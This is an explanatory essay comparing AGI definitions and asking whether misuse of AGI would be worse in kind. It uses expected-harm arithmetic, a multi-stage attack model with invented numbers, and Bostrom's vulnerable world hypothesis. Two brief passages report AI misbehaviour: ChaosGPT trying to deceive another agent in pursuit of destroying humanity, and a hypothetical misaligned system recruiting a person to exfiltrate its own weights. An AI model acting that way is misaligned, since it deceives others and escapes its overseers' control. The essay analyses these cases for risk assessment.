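# Sub-AGI systems and AGI in risk analysis: why the difference matters for misuse

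## What AGI, sub-AGI and misuse mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. An AI system that falls short of this is sub-AGI. Analysts of catastrophic risk often treat the two separately, especially when they study misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to cause harm on purpose. They ask whether the same malicious request would do a different kind of damage if made to an AGI. For example, if someone wanted help shutting down a city's power supply, a stronger system might only make success more likely, or it might make possible something that no weaker system could have helped with at all.

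How much the difference between sub-AGI systems and AGI matters for misuse depends on what counts as AGI, and the term has been used loosely. Its earliest known use was in a 1997 paper by the physicist Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security, which discussed arms and dangerous technology and went almost unnoticed for eight years. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with the same term around 2002 as the title for a book about machines with general abilities, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site.

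### Narrow, broad and general systems

Narrow AI does one kind of task. A chess program is a familiar example, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, is a more consequential one. Neither is useful outside its field, although *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) credits AlphaFold with an understanding of proteins far beyond any human's.

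Developers train the large language models behind chatbots and AI agents to predict the next word of a text, but models that do this well can also do many other things, from drafting contracts to writing software. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google considers this breadth enough for AGI. In an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, he argues that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because from then on there was no end to what one could ask of a model. Under most definitions, though, a broad model with serious gaps is still a sub-AGI system, and becomes AGI only once those gaps have closed.

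For misuse, the practical difference between sub-AGI systems and AGI is how much work the user still has to do. A narrow tool handles one step, and its user must understand all the others. A broad model helps with many steps but does some of them badly. An AGI could in principle do every step that a skilled person can do at a computer.

### Four definitions of AGI

The best-known definition of AGI is in the charter that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published in 2018: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It is based on output at work, so the system must cover a wide range of jobs, do them better than people and do them largely alone. As 吴 (2026) observes in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, it does not require consciousness or human-like thinking. The charter includes no test for meeting the definition and no exemption for physical labour, so careful readers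 could disagree about whether nursing and plumbing count towards "most".

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023, replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a scale. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises the framework as separating depth, or how well a system performs a given task, from breadth, or how many kinds of task it can perform. A system's level depends on how well it performs relative to skilled adults. The company still uses the framework. When Shah and colleagues set out how Google DeepMind means to build AGI safely, they took Level 4 as their target, an AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Unlike the charter's threshold, this one excludes manual work.

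Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, turned to psychology instead. Their yardstick is a well-educated adult: an AGI has to equal or surpass such a person both in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. They propose to check this by giving AI systems the sorts of test that psychologists give to people. They start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that rests on about a century of test results, and take ten broad abilities from it:

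- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

Each ability is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% is AGI. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but zero for long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that equal weighting is one of many possible choices and that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they want evaluators to publish the score for each ability along with the total.

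Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, prefers the phrase "powerful AI" and sets a bar well above an educated adult. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use everything that a person working remotely can use, including the internet, and can direct laboratory equipment through a computer. It works alone on a task for days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The number and speed of the copies affect how much skilled labour one owner commands. None of the other three definitions covers this, though it may matter as much for misuse as the model's intelligence does.

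Different definitions of AGI can move forecasts by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Its median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 69 years later, 2116, for the full automation of labour, which requires employers to put the machines to work. Sarma and colleagues do not attribute all disagreement to definitions, and they report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

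### Three properties that can come apart

In the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, which opposes building AGI, the physicist Anthony Aguirre treats AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is the capacity to pursue a goal without someone supervising each step, generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, and intelligence is how well it handles them.

A system can have intelligence, generality or autonomy without the other two. A superhuman chess program is intelligent in this sense but narrow. Musser contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but can only calculate, with the first large language models, which were general but could barely write a coherent paragraph. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, has a lot of autonomy but almost no intelligence or generality, yet worms have done expensive damage. A chatbot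 that answers hard questions in any field but never acts has generality and intelligence but little autonomy.

I think this is a more useful way to analyze misuse than a single threshold, because each property relieves a malicious user of a different burden.

An AI's intelligence makes up for expertise its user lacks, its generality for missing specialist tools, and its autonomy for missing time and helpers. Aguirre (2025) argues in *How to not build AGI* that general, powerful systems already exist and that strong institutions should manage them, but that a runaway to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) should be prohibited.

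### Uneven capabilities

Real AI systems improve faster at some tasks than at others. Researchers call a system's capabilities uneven, or "jagged", when it is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is an example. 吴 reports scores of 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; 59.3% on a set of complex professional tasks; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles ordinary office processes. According to 吴, the scores differ because Astra excels when the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but often fails when the work is long and the goal is vague.

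Reliability is also uneven. Huxiu's article on GPT-6 reports that Astra can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only on tasks of about 70 minutes at 80%. Which figure matters for misuse depends on the crime. Someone who can fail and try again with little risk may accept a 50% success rate, but someone whose first failure would bring the police needs the higher rate.

The software around a model also affects what it can do. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. The test requires a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. A year earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had named this general type of arrangement a "capability contortion", in which developers use a strength,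 such as a very long working memory, to cover for a weakness, such as the inability to store anything permanently. They warn that the result can look more general than it is. That is a fair point about intelligence, but the danger remains because a malicious user benefits from the adapter whether or not it counts as intelligence.

Because AI abilities develop unevenly, a dangerous one can also appear well before AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could run sophisticated campaigns against critical infrastructure. They state that such systems can arrive before or after AGI. Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, even though it had trouble with office work.

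### What counts as misuse

Shah and colleagues divide the severe harms AI might cause into four areas, according to what drives each harm. A blackout can illustrate all four.

In misuse, a user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent, as when a hacker has an AI system attack the grid. In misalignment, the system itself takes a harmful action that it knows its developer did not intend. Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly, so a bias the model picked up in training counts. A mistake involves no ill will. Their example is an AI agent that runs a power grid, lacks the information that a line needs maintenance, and burns the line out by overloading it. Structural risks arise when many people, organisations and AI systems interact and no single one is at fault, as might happen if competing power companies each cut their safety margins to keep up with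 the others.

Shah and colleagues separate the four areas because they call for different remedies. Limits on who may use a model can stop a hacker, but they don't prevent a model from misbehaving for an honest customer. The areas also overlap. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the trained numbers that make up the model.

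Under their definition, misuse has to go against the developer's intent, so a developer that uses its own model to harm other people has not misused it. The broader meaning covers anyone who uses an AI system to cause harm they intend, whether they are an outside user or the head of the company that developed it.

A simple piece of arithmetic helps to show where AI might make misuse worse:

expected harm = number of people who try × chance of success × harm if they succeed

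In a hypothetical case where 2,000 people try, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and each success kills 50 people, the expected harm is 100 deaths. If one person tries, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, the expected harm is also 100 deaths. Few governments would plan for these two cases in the same way, so the product is a starting point, and the number of people who try, their chance of success and the harm from each success also need separate attention.

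The formula also uses averages, which can misstate the expected harm. Suppose one attacker has a 50% chance of killing 100 people and another has a 1% chance of killing 2. Multiplying chance by harm for each attacker and adding the results gives about 50 expected deaths. Multiplying the number of attackers (2) by their average chance of success (25.5%) and the average death toll of a successful attack (51) gives only 26. The second figure is too low because the more capable attacker is also attempting the greater harm. When capability and intended harm rise together like this, calculating the expected harm separately for each attacker is more accurate.

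AI can affect every factor. It may affect the first by making a task easier, which could tempt more people to try it. Uplift, which affects the second, is the usual term for how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools available without it. A system that can coordinate a larger operation affects the third. Misuse gets worse in degree when familiar crimes become more frequent or more successful. The claim that AGI would make it worse in kind is easiest to state for harms where the chance of success used to be practically zero for almost everyone, because the number of people who try starts to matter only once that chance rises.

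### Whether AGI has arrived

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He presented this as his personal belief and left users to judge for themselves. OpenAI did not officially call the model AGI, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Three days later Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplied the chips, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

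Only days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had sounded much less enthusiastic about the term. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) reports that he complained on a podcast that nobody had defined AGI well, and said he had been about to call it "an irrelevant marketing term". 吴 also reports that Altman stopped just short of calling it that.

Whether a system counted as AGI used to have financial consequences. Under OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which began in 2019, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes the attempts to make this clause workable. An agreement from 2023 reportedly tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would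 have to confirm any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They changed the terms again on 27 April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would run through 2032 and that OpenAI's payments to it would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison takes the quoted phrase to mean that the clause no longer exists. The claim therefore had no contractual effect by the time Brockman spoke in September.

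Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, while others use it to mean something else, such as machine consciousness.

By Agüera y Arcas's definition, AGI arrived years ago. Brockman judges that it has also arrived if AGI means systems that are "generally smarter than humans", the looser wording that Constantin (2026) attributes to OpenAI in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

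The charter's definition is harder to satisfy. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI thinks Astra likely marks the onset of AGI in that sense. The September evidence does not support this, because a system that manages 41.4% on office processes is not yet outperforming people at most paid work, even excluding manual jobs. Huxiu also describes an AI-managed shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent, approved leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. One shop proves little, but running a shop is the sort of work the charter's definition covers.

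Whether Astra counts as AGI under "Levels of AGI" depends on the level. Level 4 requires top performance over a wide range of tasks. Astra's mathematics may well belong at that level, but its office work does not. It is much easier to defend placing Astra at one of the lower levels.

GPT-5 was not AGI by the scored definition, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes the same about the systems tested in 2025, because the definition requires parity across the whole profile. Those scores predate Astra, but there is some reason to doubt that Astra would get full marks. Huxiu notes that Astra invented its own notation while solving unfamiliar puzzles but could not carry it over to the next task, which looks like the weakness in long-term memory seen in earlier systems.

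Amodei's definition of powerful AI is the most demanding of the four, and Astra meets only parts of it. Fried reports that Astra helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. It can also work through the same screens and keyboards as an office employee, but it falls short of Amodei's requirement that it do so more skillfully than the most capable humans. Running millions of copies, which is also part of the definition, depends more on hardware than on skill, and Amodei expects computing clusters large enough to do this by about 2027.

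## The view that misuse of AGI would be worse in kind

Amodei, whose definition of powerful AI sets the highest bar of the four, has made one of the fullest arguments that misuse of such a system would be worse in kind. His January 2026 essay supposes that developers have solved misalignment, so that AI systems do what people want, and that anyone can rent one. The danger then comes from the people who rent them. Bill Joy raised a similar concern much earlier in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), which warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would bring "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Joy wanted humanity to give up whole areas of technology, which Amodei thinks is too pessimistic.

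The argument combines several mechanisms, and they do not all depend on AGI to the same degree.

### Ability and motive

Mass killing takes both the ability and the wish to do it, and Amodei argues that few people have both. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, self-discipline and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers can carry out a school shooting but can't start an epidemic. Ability and motive may therefore be negatively correlated, and that correlation protects everyone else as long as the worst weapons require years of training.

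There have been exceptions. The mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, who worked in biodefence, seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people by Amodei's count. None of them used a contagious agent, though Aum Shinrikyo tried to. Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology at Kyoto University, attempted to produce Ebola as well as anthrax for the cult but lacked the expertise and resources to succeed.

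A hypothetical example shows what could happen if AI broke the correlation. Suppose a country has 100 million adults, of whom 10,000 have the skill to start an epidemic. One adult in a million would like to start one, but only one in 10 million of the skilled would. The expected number of people with both the skill and the wish is then 0.001. Training another 10,000 similar scientists would raise it to 0.002, while an AGI that gave every adult the skill would raise it to 100. The AGI would increase the number of people with the skill 10,000-fold, but the expected number with both the skill and the wish 100,000-fold.

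Amodei's claim is stronger than the usual one. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens, and treats the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to the number of such people. If Amodei is right about the correlation, the chance would rise faster than the number of people, because the newcomers would on average be more dangerous than the existing experts.

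One reason to doubt the correlation is that many terrorists are fairly well educated. Amodei replies that if an attack takes great ability, the people who succeed at it will be able, however rare the motive is among able people in general. This accounts for the successful attackers but would not explain a high level of education among those who tried and failed. Amodei gives no figures for that group, so the size of the correlation remains a guess.

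The objection Amodei rates highest is that people may not want to use the ability even when they have it. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim, doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people and takes months of patience. Kinds of murder also go in and out of fashion. Amodei notes that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, although no change in technology explains the shift.

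The history of these fashions is evidence against the simple rule that people commit whatever crimes they can. As Amodei points out, it also makes it unwise to rely on a motive staying rare, and ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have been very patient. In the invented country, even if only one in 50 of the 100 dangerous people were persistent enough to carry out an attack, there would still be two, 2,000 times the original figure. Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes widely possible, but over a few years and millions of people he sees a serious risk of a major attack, with casualties that could reach the millions.

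This mechanism works with any system that supplies whatever its user lacks, even one that meets no definition of AGI. Amodei thought in January that existing models, without safeguards, were probably nearing the point where they could help someone with a technical degree outside biology through the whole process of making a biological weapon. AGI would extend this help to people with no technical training and to other kinds of weapons.

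### Completing every stage of a plan

Most plans for mass harm have several stages, and failure at any stage ends the attempt. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed even though the group had the motive and a trained virologist. A would-be attacker who lacks a skill can try to recruit someone who has it, but every recruit might reveal the plan. If ten accomplices each had a 10% chance of going to the police, the chance that none did would be only 35%. A general system that could do the specialists' work would supply the missing skill and remove the need to trust anyone with the secret.

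Amodei worries less about a model reciting facts than about it guiding a person of average ability through a long process over weeks or months, helping like technical support each time something goes wrong. A model with broad abilities but some gaps can do this only until the user needs help with something that falls in one of those gaps.

A simple model shows how much breadth could matter. The numbers are invented, and the stages do not represent any real weapon. A plan has five stages, all of which must succeed, and an unaided attacker has an independent 0.2 chance of success at each. The chance of completing the plan is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. An AI system then raises the chance of success at some of the stages to 0.9.

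| Stages raised to 0.9 | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Compared with no help | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.032% | 1 | 3% |
| One | 0.14% | 4.5 times | 13% |
| Two | 0.65% | 20 times | 48% |
| Three | 2.9% | 91 times | 95% |
| Four | 13% | 410 times | Near certainty |
| Five | 59% | About 1,850 times | Near certainty |

The last column is the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. If *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, this is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰.

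Every stage that the system improves multiplies the chance of success by 4.5. Help with a single stage adds about a tenth of a percentage point if the attacker has no other help, but 46 points if the system has already improved the other four stages. The best argument for singling out generality is that the last stage to be improved adds far more to the chance of success than the first, even when each stage improves by the same amount.

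But the table also shows that partial help matters. If 100 people try, a system that helps with only two of the five stages raises the chance of a catastrophe from 3% to 48%, and help with a third stage raises it to 95%. Help with the last two stages can then add at most five percentage points. Most of the increase in risk therefore comes while the system is still sub-AGI if many people are willing to try, but it comes with the last two stages if only one group is likely to try, and only once.

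A large gap in a system's abilities can make an attack much less likely to succeed. Suppose a system raises the chance of success to 0.99 at four of a plan's five stages, but the fifth is so hard for the attacker that the chance there is 0.01. The plan then succeeds less than 1% of the time. A system that brought all five stages to 0.7 would give the attacker a 17% chance. For plans like this one, an evenly capable system is more dangerous than one that is superb at most stages and useless at one. However, the uneven system could become much more dangerous very quickly once its developer fixed the weak point.

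### How far to trust the stage model

Risk analysts use models of this kind. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine, each for a different type of cyberattack. They estimated the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage, first without AI and then with it. To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps and multiplied the probabilities. Nine security experts estimated AI's effect for one of the models, and language models simulating experts did so for the other eight.

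In seven of the nine models, estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. All four factors contributed to the increase, and none dominated. AI helped more with three of the 14 categories of step than with the others. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, because the estimates are expert judgement and not a count of real attacks. Still, their results suggest that a model in which AI improves some stages and not others is more accurate than one in which it improves all stages equally.

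The weakest assumption in the five-stage example is that the stages are independent. Multiplying is always correct if each probability assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded, and Murray and colleagues asked their experts for such estimates. These estimates are hard to make well in practice. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), who want AI companies to adopt common danger thresholds, multiply stages in the same way in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* and acknowledge that they neglect correlation between the stages.

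Correlation between stages can change the answer a lot, because a person who is good at one stage is often good at the next. Suppose half of all attackers are competent, with a 0.35 chance of success at every stage, and half are incompetent, with a 0.05 chance. The average at each stage is still 0.2, but 0.26% of attempts now succeed, about eight times the figure from multiplying the averages. An AGI that lifted everyone to 0.9 would raise the success rate by a factor of about 225, not 1,850. Ignoring correlation therefore underestimates unaided attackers and exaggerates the difference AI makes.

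The 100 attempts may not be independent either. If the attackers all use the same model, they may repeat its mistakes. If there is a 50% chance that the model's advice contains a fatal error that no user would notice, the chance of at least one success can't exceed 50%, however many people try. But attackers who can learn from their own failures, or from other people's, will have a better chance than the table shows.

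Some stages can also be completed in more than one way. Murray and colleagues and Anterola and colleagues both account for this by counting a stage with two alternative methods as failed only if both methods fail. An attacker with two independent methods at every stage, each with a 0.2 chance of success, has a 0.36 chance at each stage and about a 0.6% chance overall. That is 19 times the original figure, although the attacker is no better at any single method. A general system could therefore be dangerous simply because it can give an attacker many ways to do the same thing.

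The assumption that software can improve every stage is doubtful for weapons that need rare materials. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that attackers who want biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons face physical obstacles as well as gaps in their knowledge, because they have to get materials, manufacture the weapon and distribute it without anyone noticing. In the five-stage example, one stage that software can't improve limits the chance of success to 20% even if the other four become perfect, and two such stages limit it to 4%.

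Some physical stages are still within reach. Amodei's powerful AI can order materials, direct laboratory equipment and instruct people. The Windows on Theory essay treats biological weapons as the least limited of these weapons by physical obstacles, because many potential attackers may already have access to the materials and equipment. Anterola and colleagues could not determine whether two stages in their biological model were true bottlenecks or could be bypassed by enough alternative routes, and they found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold. The case that generality would transform misuse is therefore strongest where knowledge is scarce and materials are common, and weakest for nuclear weapons.

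### Many copies at once

A person who gets help from an AGI could have the equivalent of thousands of experts rather than one, if they can pay for the computing power or steal it. At 10 times human speed, the low end of Amodei's range, 1,000 copies of the AGI running for a week would do about as much work as one person could do in 190 years.

Attackers could have each copy attempt the same crime against a different victim, which raises the number of attempts. They could divide one large operation among the copies, which raises the harm from a success. Or they could have the copies look for weaknesses in parallel and use the best one they find, which raises the chance of success. Expected harm is the product of these three factors, and all three can increase at once.

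Running many copies works best for crimes that take place entirely on computers. A thousand copies can send messages to a thousand companies, but they can't all use the same laboratory bench, and Amodei accepts that the speed of the physical world may limit them. Copies also cost money to run, and defenders can run them too. If capability depends on computing power, as the Windows on Theory essay supposes, defenders with much more of it could gain the advantage in many contests, provided they use it wisely.

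Criminals already run simple programs on many machines at once, so running many copies doesn't depend on generality. AGI would change what each copy can do without supervision. If a program often gets stuck, a thousand copies need many people to get them working again, but if it is reliable, one person giving the order may be enough.

### New attacks and quick responses

The mechanisms described so far would make known kinds of attack easier. An AGI might also devise new kinds of attack, which nobody would have prepared for. In ordinary game theory, both players know all the moves available. The Windows on Theory essay points out that this assumption fails when one player is much more intelligent than the other, because the more intelligent player can predict the opponent's strategy and may have moves that the opponent doesn't know exist.

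Amodei's most extreme example is mirror life. The molecules of all known organisms have a particular "handedness", and an organism built from their mirror images might be indigestible to everything that breaks down biological material on Earth. In the worst case, it could spread unchecked and crowd out other life. Prominent scientists warned about mirror life in a 2024 letter, and according to the accompanying report, mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades. Amodei fears that an AI system far more capable than today's could shorten that time and help someone make them. Scientists are very uncertain about whether anyone could make such an organism and what it would do.

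Discovery of this kind does not obviously require AGI. In 2022, researchers used a narrow system, built for designing drugs, to look for toxic molecules. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside report that within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including known nerve agents and new molecules that may be deadlier. But someone with that list would still have to choose a molecule, make it and use it, and AGI might provide the help needed for all of those steps too.

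A general system could also adapt to its opponents' responses. A computer worm does what its author wrote, so it stops spreading once defenders fix the flaw it relies on. An AGI directing the same attack could notice that the method had failed, work out why and switch to another. In the stage model, the attacker would find another route each time defenders lowered the odds at one stage. Speed matters here as much as intelligence. Amodei imagines AI systems that take ten mental steps for each one a person takes, which might let them change plans before a human committee had agreed on its first response.

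Defenders may not have to rely on human committees. If their systems are as good as the attacker's, the speed of the attacker's system is no longer an advantage in itself. The argument from adaptation therefore depends on a gap between the two sides, which is most likely to be large just after one side has acquired a new system.

### Harm that nobody can reverse

The last mechanism is that misuse of AGI might leave people no opportunity to recover or learn from it. People do both after most crimes and accidents. Banks refund stolen money, engineers rebuild power stations, and governments write new rules.

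The damage may be impossible to stop once it has begun. A pathogen spreads without further help from the person who released it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside give the example of the COVID-19 variant omicron, which infected one in four Americans and one in two Europeans within 100 days of scientists identifying it. They also stress that if many research groups can release a dangerous system and only one thinks the benefits outweigh the risks, that group decides for everyone. It may be too late to reverse the decision once someone has used the system to build a weapon.

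Knowledge is also hard to take back. If an AGI found a cheap way to kill millions of people and the method became public, stopping one attacker would not stop others. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* includes scenarios in which automated research lets terrorist groups or even individuals quickly and secretly develop extremely destructive weapons, and in which the spread of such weapons leaves the world permanently vulnerable. Martin rates gradual social decay as plausible but mostly not severe enough to end humanity's prospects, except for the spread of dangerous weapons. Martin says these ratings come from intuition, so they are useful for deciding what to study but do not show how likely these outcomes are.

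### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts these worries in a more general form, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

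To show what a black ball might look like, he imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. No such method exists, because real bombs need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. If one had existed, governments could have tried to ban nuclear physics or confiscate glass, but someone would have leaked or rediscovered the secret. Nihilists, extortionists and people acting out of curiosity would have destroyed many cities.

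The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
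- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems that require countries to cooperate.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls this last group the "apocalyptic residual". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade.

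Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability is closest to the argument about AGI. In this case, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would make devastation extremely likely. Ease and destructiveness can substitute for each other. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a biological agent in that time that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. His reasoning is close to the last column of the stage table. If enough people are able to act, at least one of them will almost certainly want to, even if the chance for each person is tiny.

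Bostrom's hypothesis covers technology in general, and AGI could affect the risk it describes in two ways. It could make existing dangerous technologies easier to use, which would give more members of the apocalyptic residual the power to act. It could also speed up research, so that humanity draws both white and black balls from the urn faster. A general system could do both across many fields, including some where nobody is watching for a black ball, while a narrow system could do so only within its own field.

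Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed, since a vulnerability could be removed if someone invents an affordable protection. But to protect against black balls in general, he thinks the world would need much stronger preventive policing and global governance, including surveillance that many people would find intolerable. This makes an error in either direction more harmful, since rulers and companies could misuse those powers.

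### ChaosGPT

In April 2023, somebody gave an AI agent called ChaosGPT the goals of destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality, and told it to keep going until it had finished. ChaosGPT was a modified version of Auto-GPT, an open-source program that let a language model set itself tasks and carry them out. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, it ran on GPT-3.5, although OpenAI had released the newer GPT-4 a month earlier.

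VICE's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) reports that ChaosGPT then searched the web for the most destructive weapons, found an article about the Soviet Union's largest nuclear bomb and planned to tweet about it to attract followers. It tried to recruit another AI agent to help with research, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to deceive it, failed and went back to searching the web. When VICE reported on it, ChaosGPT's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

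The agent's goal could hardly have been worse, and it could pursue that goal without supervision. But according to Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, it could not make successful long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. In the formula for expected harm, the number of attempts was one and the harm from a success would have been enormous, but the chance of success was practically zero.

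ChaosGPT was harmless, but that doesn't show that all such experiments are, and GPT-6 Astra can already complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time. Giving ChaosGPT a better model would not necessarily cause a catastrophe either, because the model might refuse and the physical obstacles would remain. The episode is better evidence about motive than about danger. Somebody gave an AI system this instruction almost as soon as the software existed, when doing so cost very little. It may have been a joke, but that would have mattered much less if the system had been capable enough.

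### What "worse in kind" can mean

People who say that misuse of AGI would be worse in kind may mean that catastrophes would become far more common. Suppose that without AI a certain disaster would happen once in 1,000 years, and that people keep attempting it at the same rate. Based on the multiples in the stage table, help with two stages would make it happen about once in 50 years, help with four about once every two and a half years, and help with all five almost twice a year. This is a difference of degree, although a society that can ignore a disaster once in 1,000 years could not function normally with two a year. There is no obvious rate at which the difference becomes one of kind, and a sub-AGI system could move the world a long way from the lowest rate towards the highest.

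They may instead mean that AGI would allow attacks that no person or group could carry out before, whatever their resources. This is a difference in kind in the ordinary sense, and mirror life would be a clear example. But such attacks might not require AGI, since a narrow system with superhuman ability in one science might make the crucial discovery. AGI is more likely to be needed when an attack requires new ideas in several fields at once, or works only if the attacker can keep changing it.

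The third possible meaning is that humanity would not recover. This is separate from the number of deaths. According to Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, the Black Death killed 200 million people, equivalent to about four billion today. That is far beyond Bostrom's threshold for devastation, yet humanity recovered. A disaster that killed fewer people could be worse in this sense if it made recovery impossible.

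Irreversibility also limits the usefulness of the formula for expected harm. People can learn from a disaster and correct a wrong estimate of the odds only if they can recover from it, which is a reason to take precautions against irreversible disasters even when the estimate is low and uncertain. Whether misuse of AGI could cause such a disaster depends partly on how capable the system is and partly on facts that no AI developer controls, such as whether mirror bacteria could survive outside a laboratory.

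## The view that the gravest misuse would come from those who control AGI

Amodei argues in his January 2026 essay that people should probably worry substantially more about someone using powerful AI to seize or keep power than about lone attackers. The most likely culprits are a government, an AI company, or a few insiders at either, all of whom already have privileged access. In the formula for expected harm, very few people would try this, but they might have a high chance of success and do immense harm.

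### Why rulers need other people

A ruler who wants protesters shot needs officers to pass on the order and soldiers to obey it. Rulers also need officials to run the ministries and workers to produce the wealth that funds the state. Any of these people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit did not attack, and the coup collapsed after three days.

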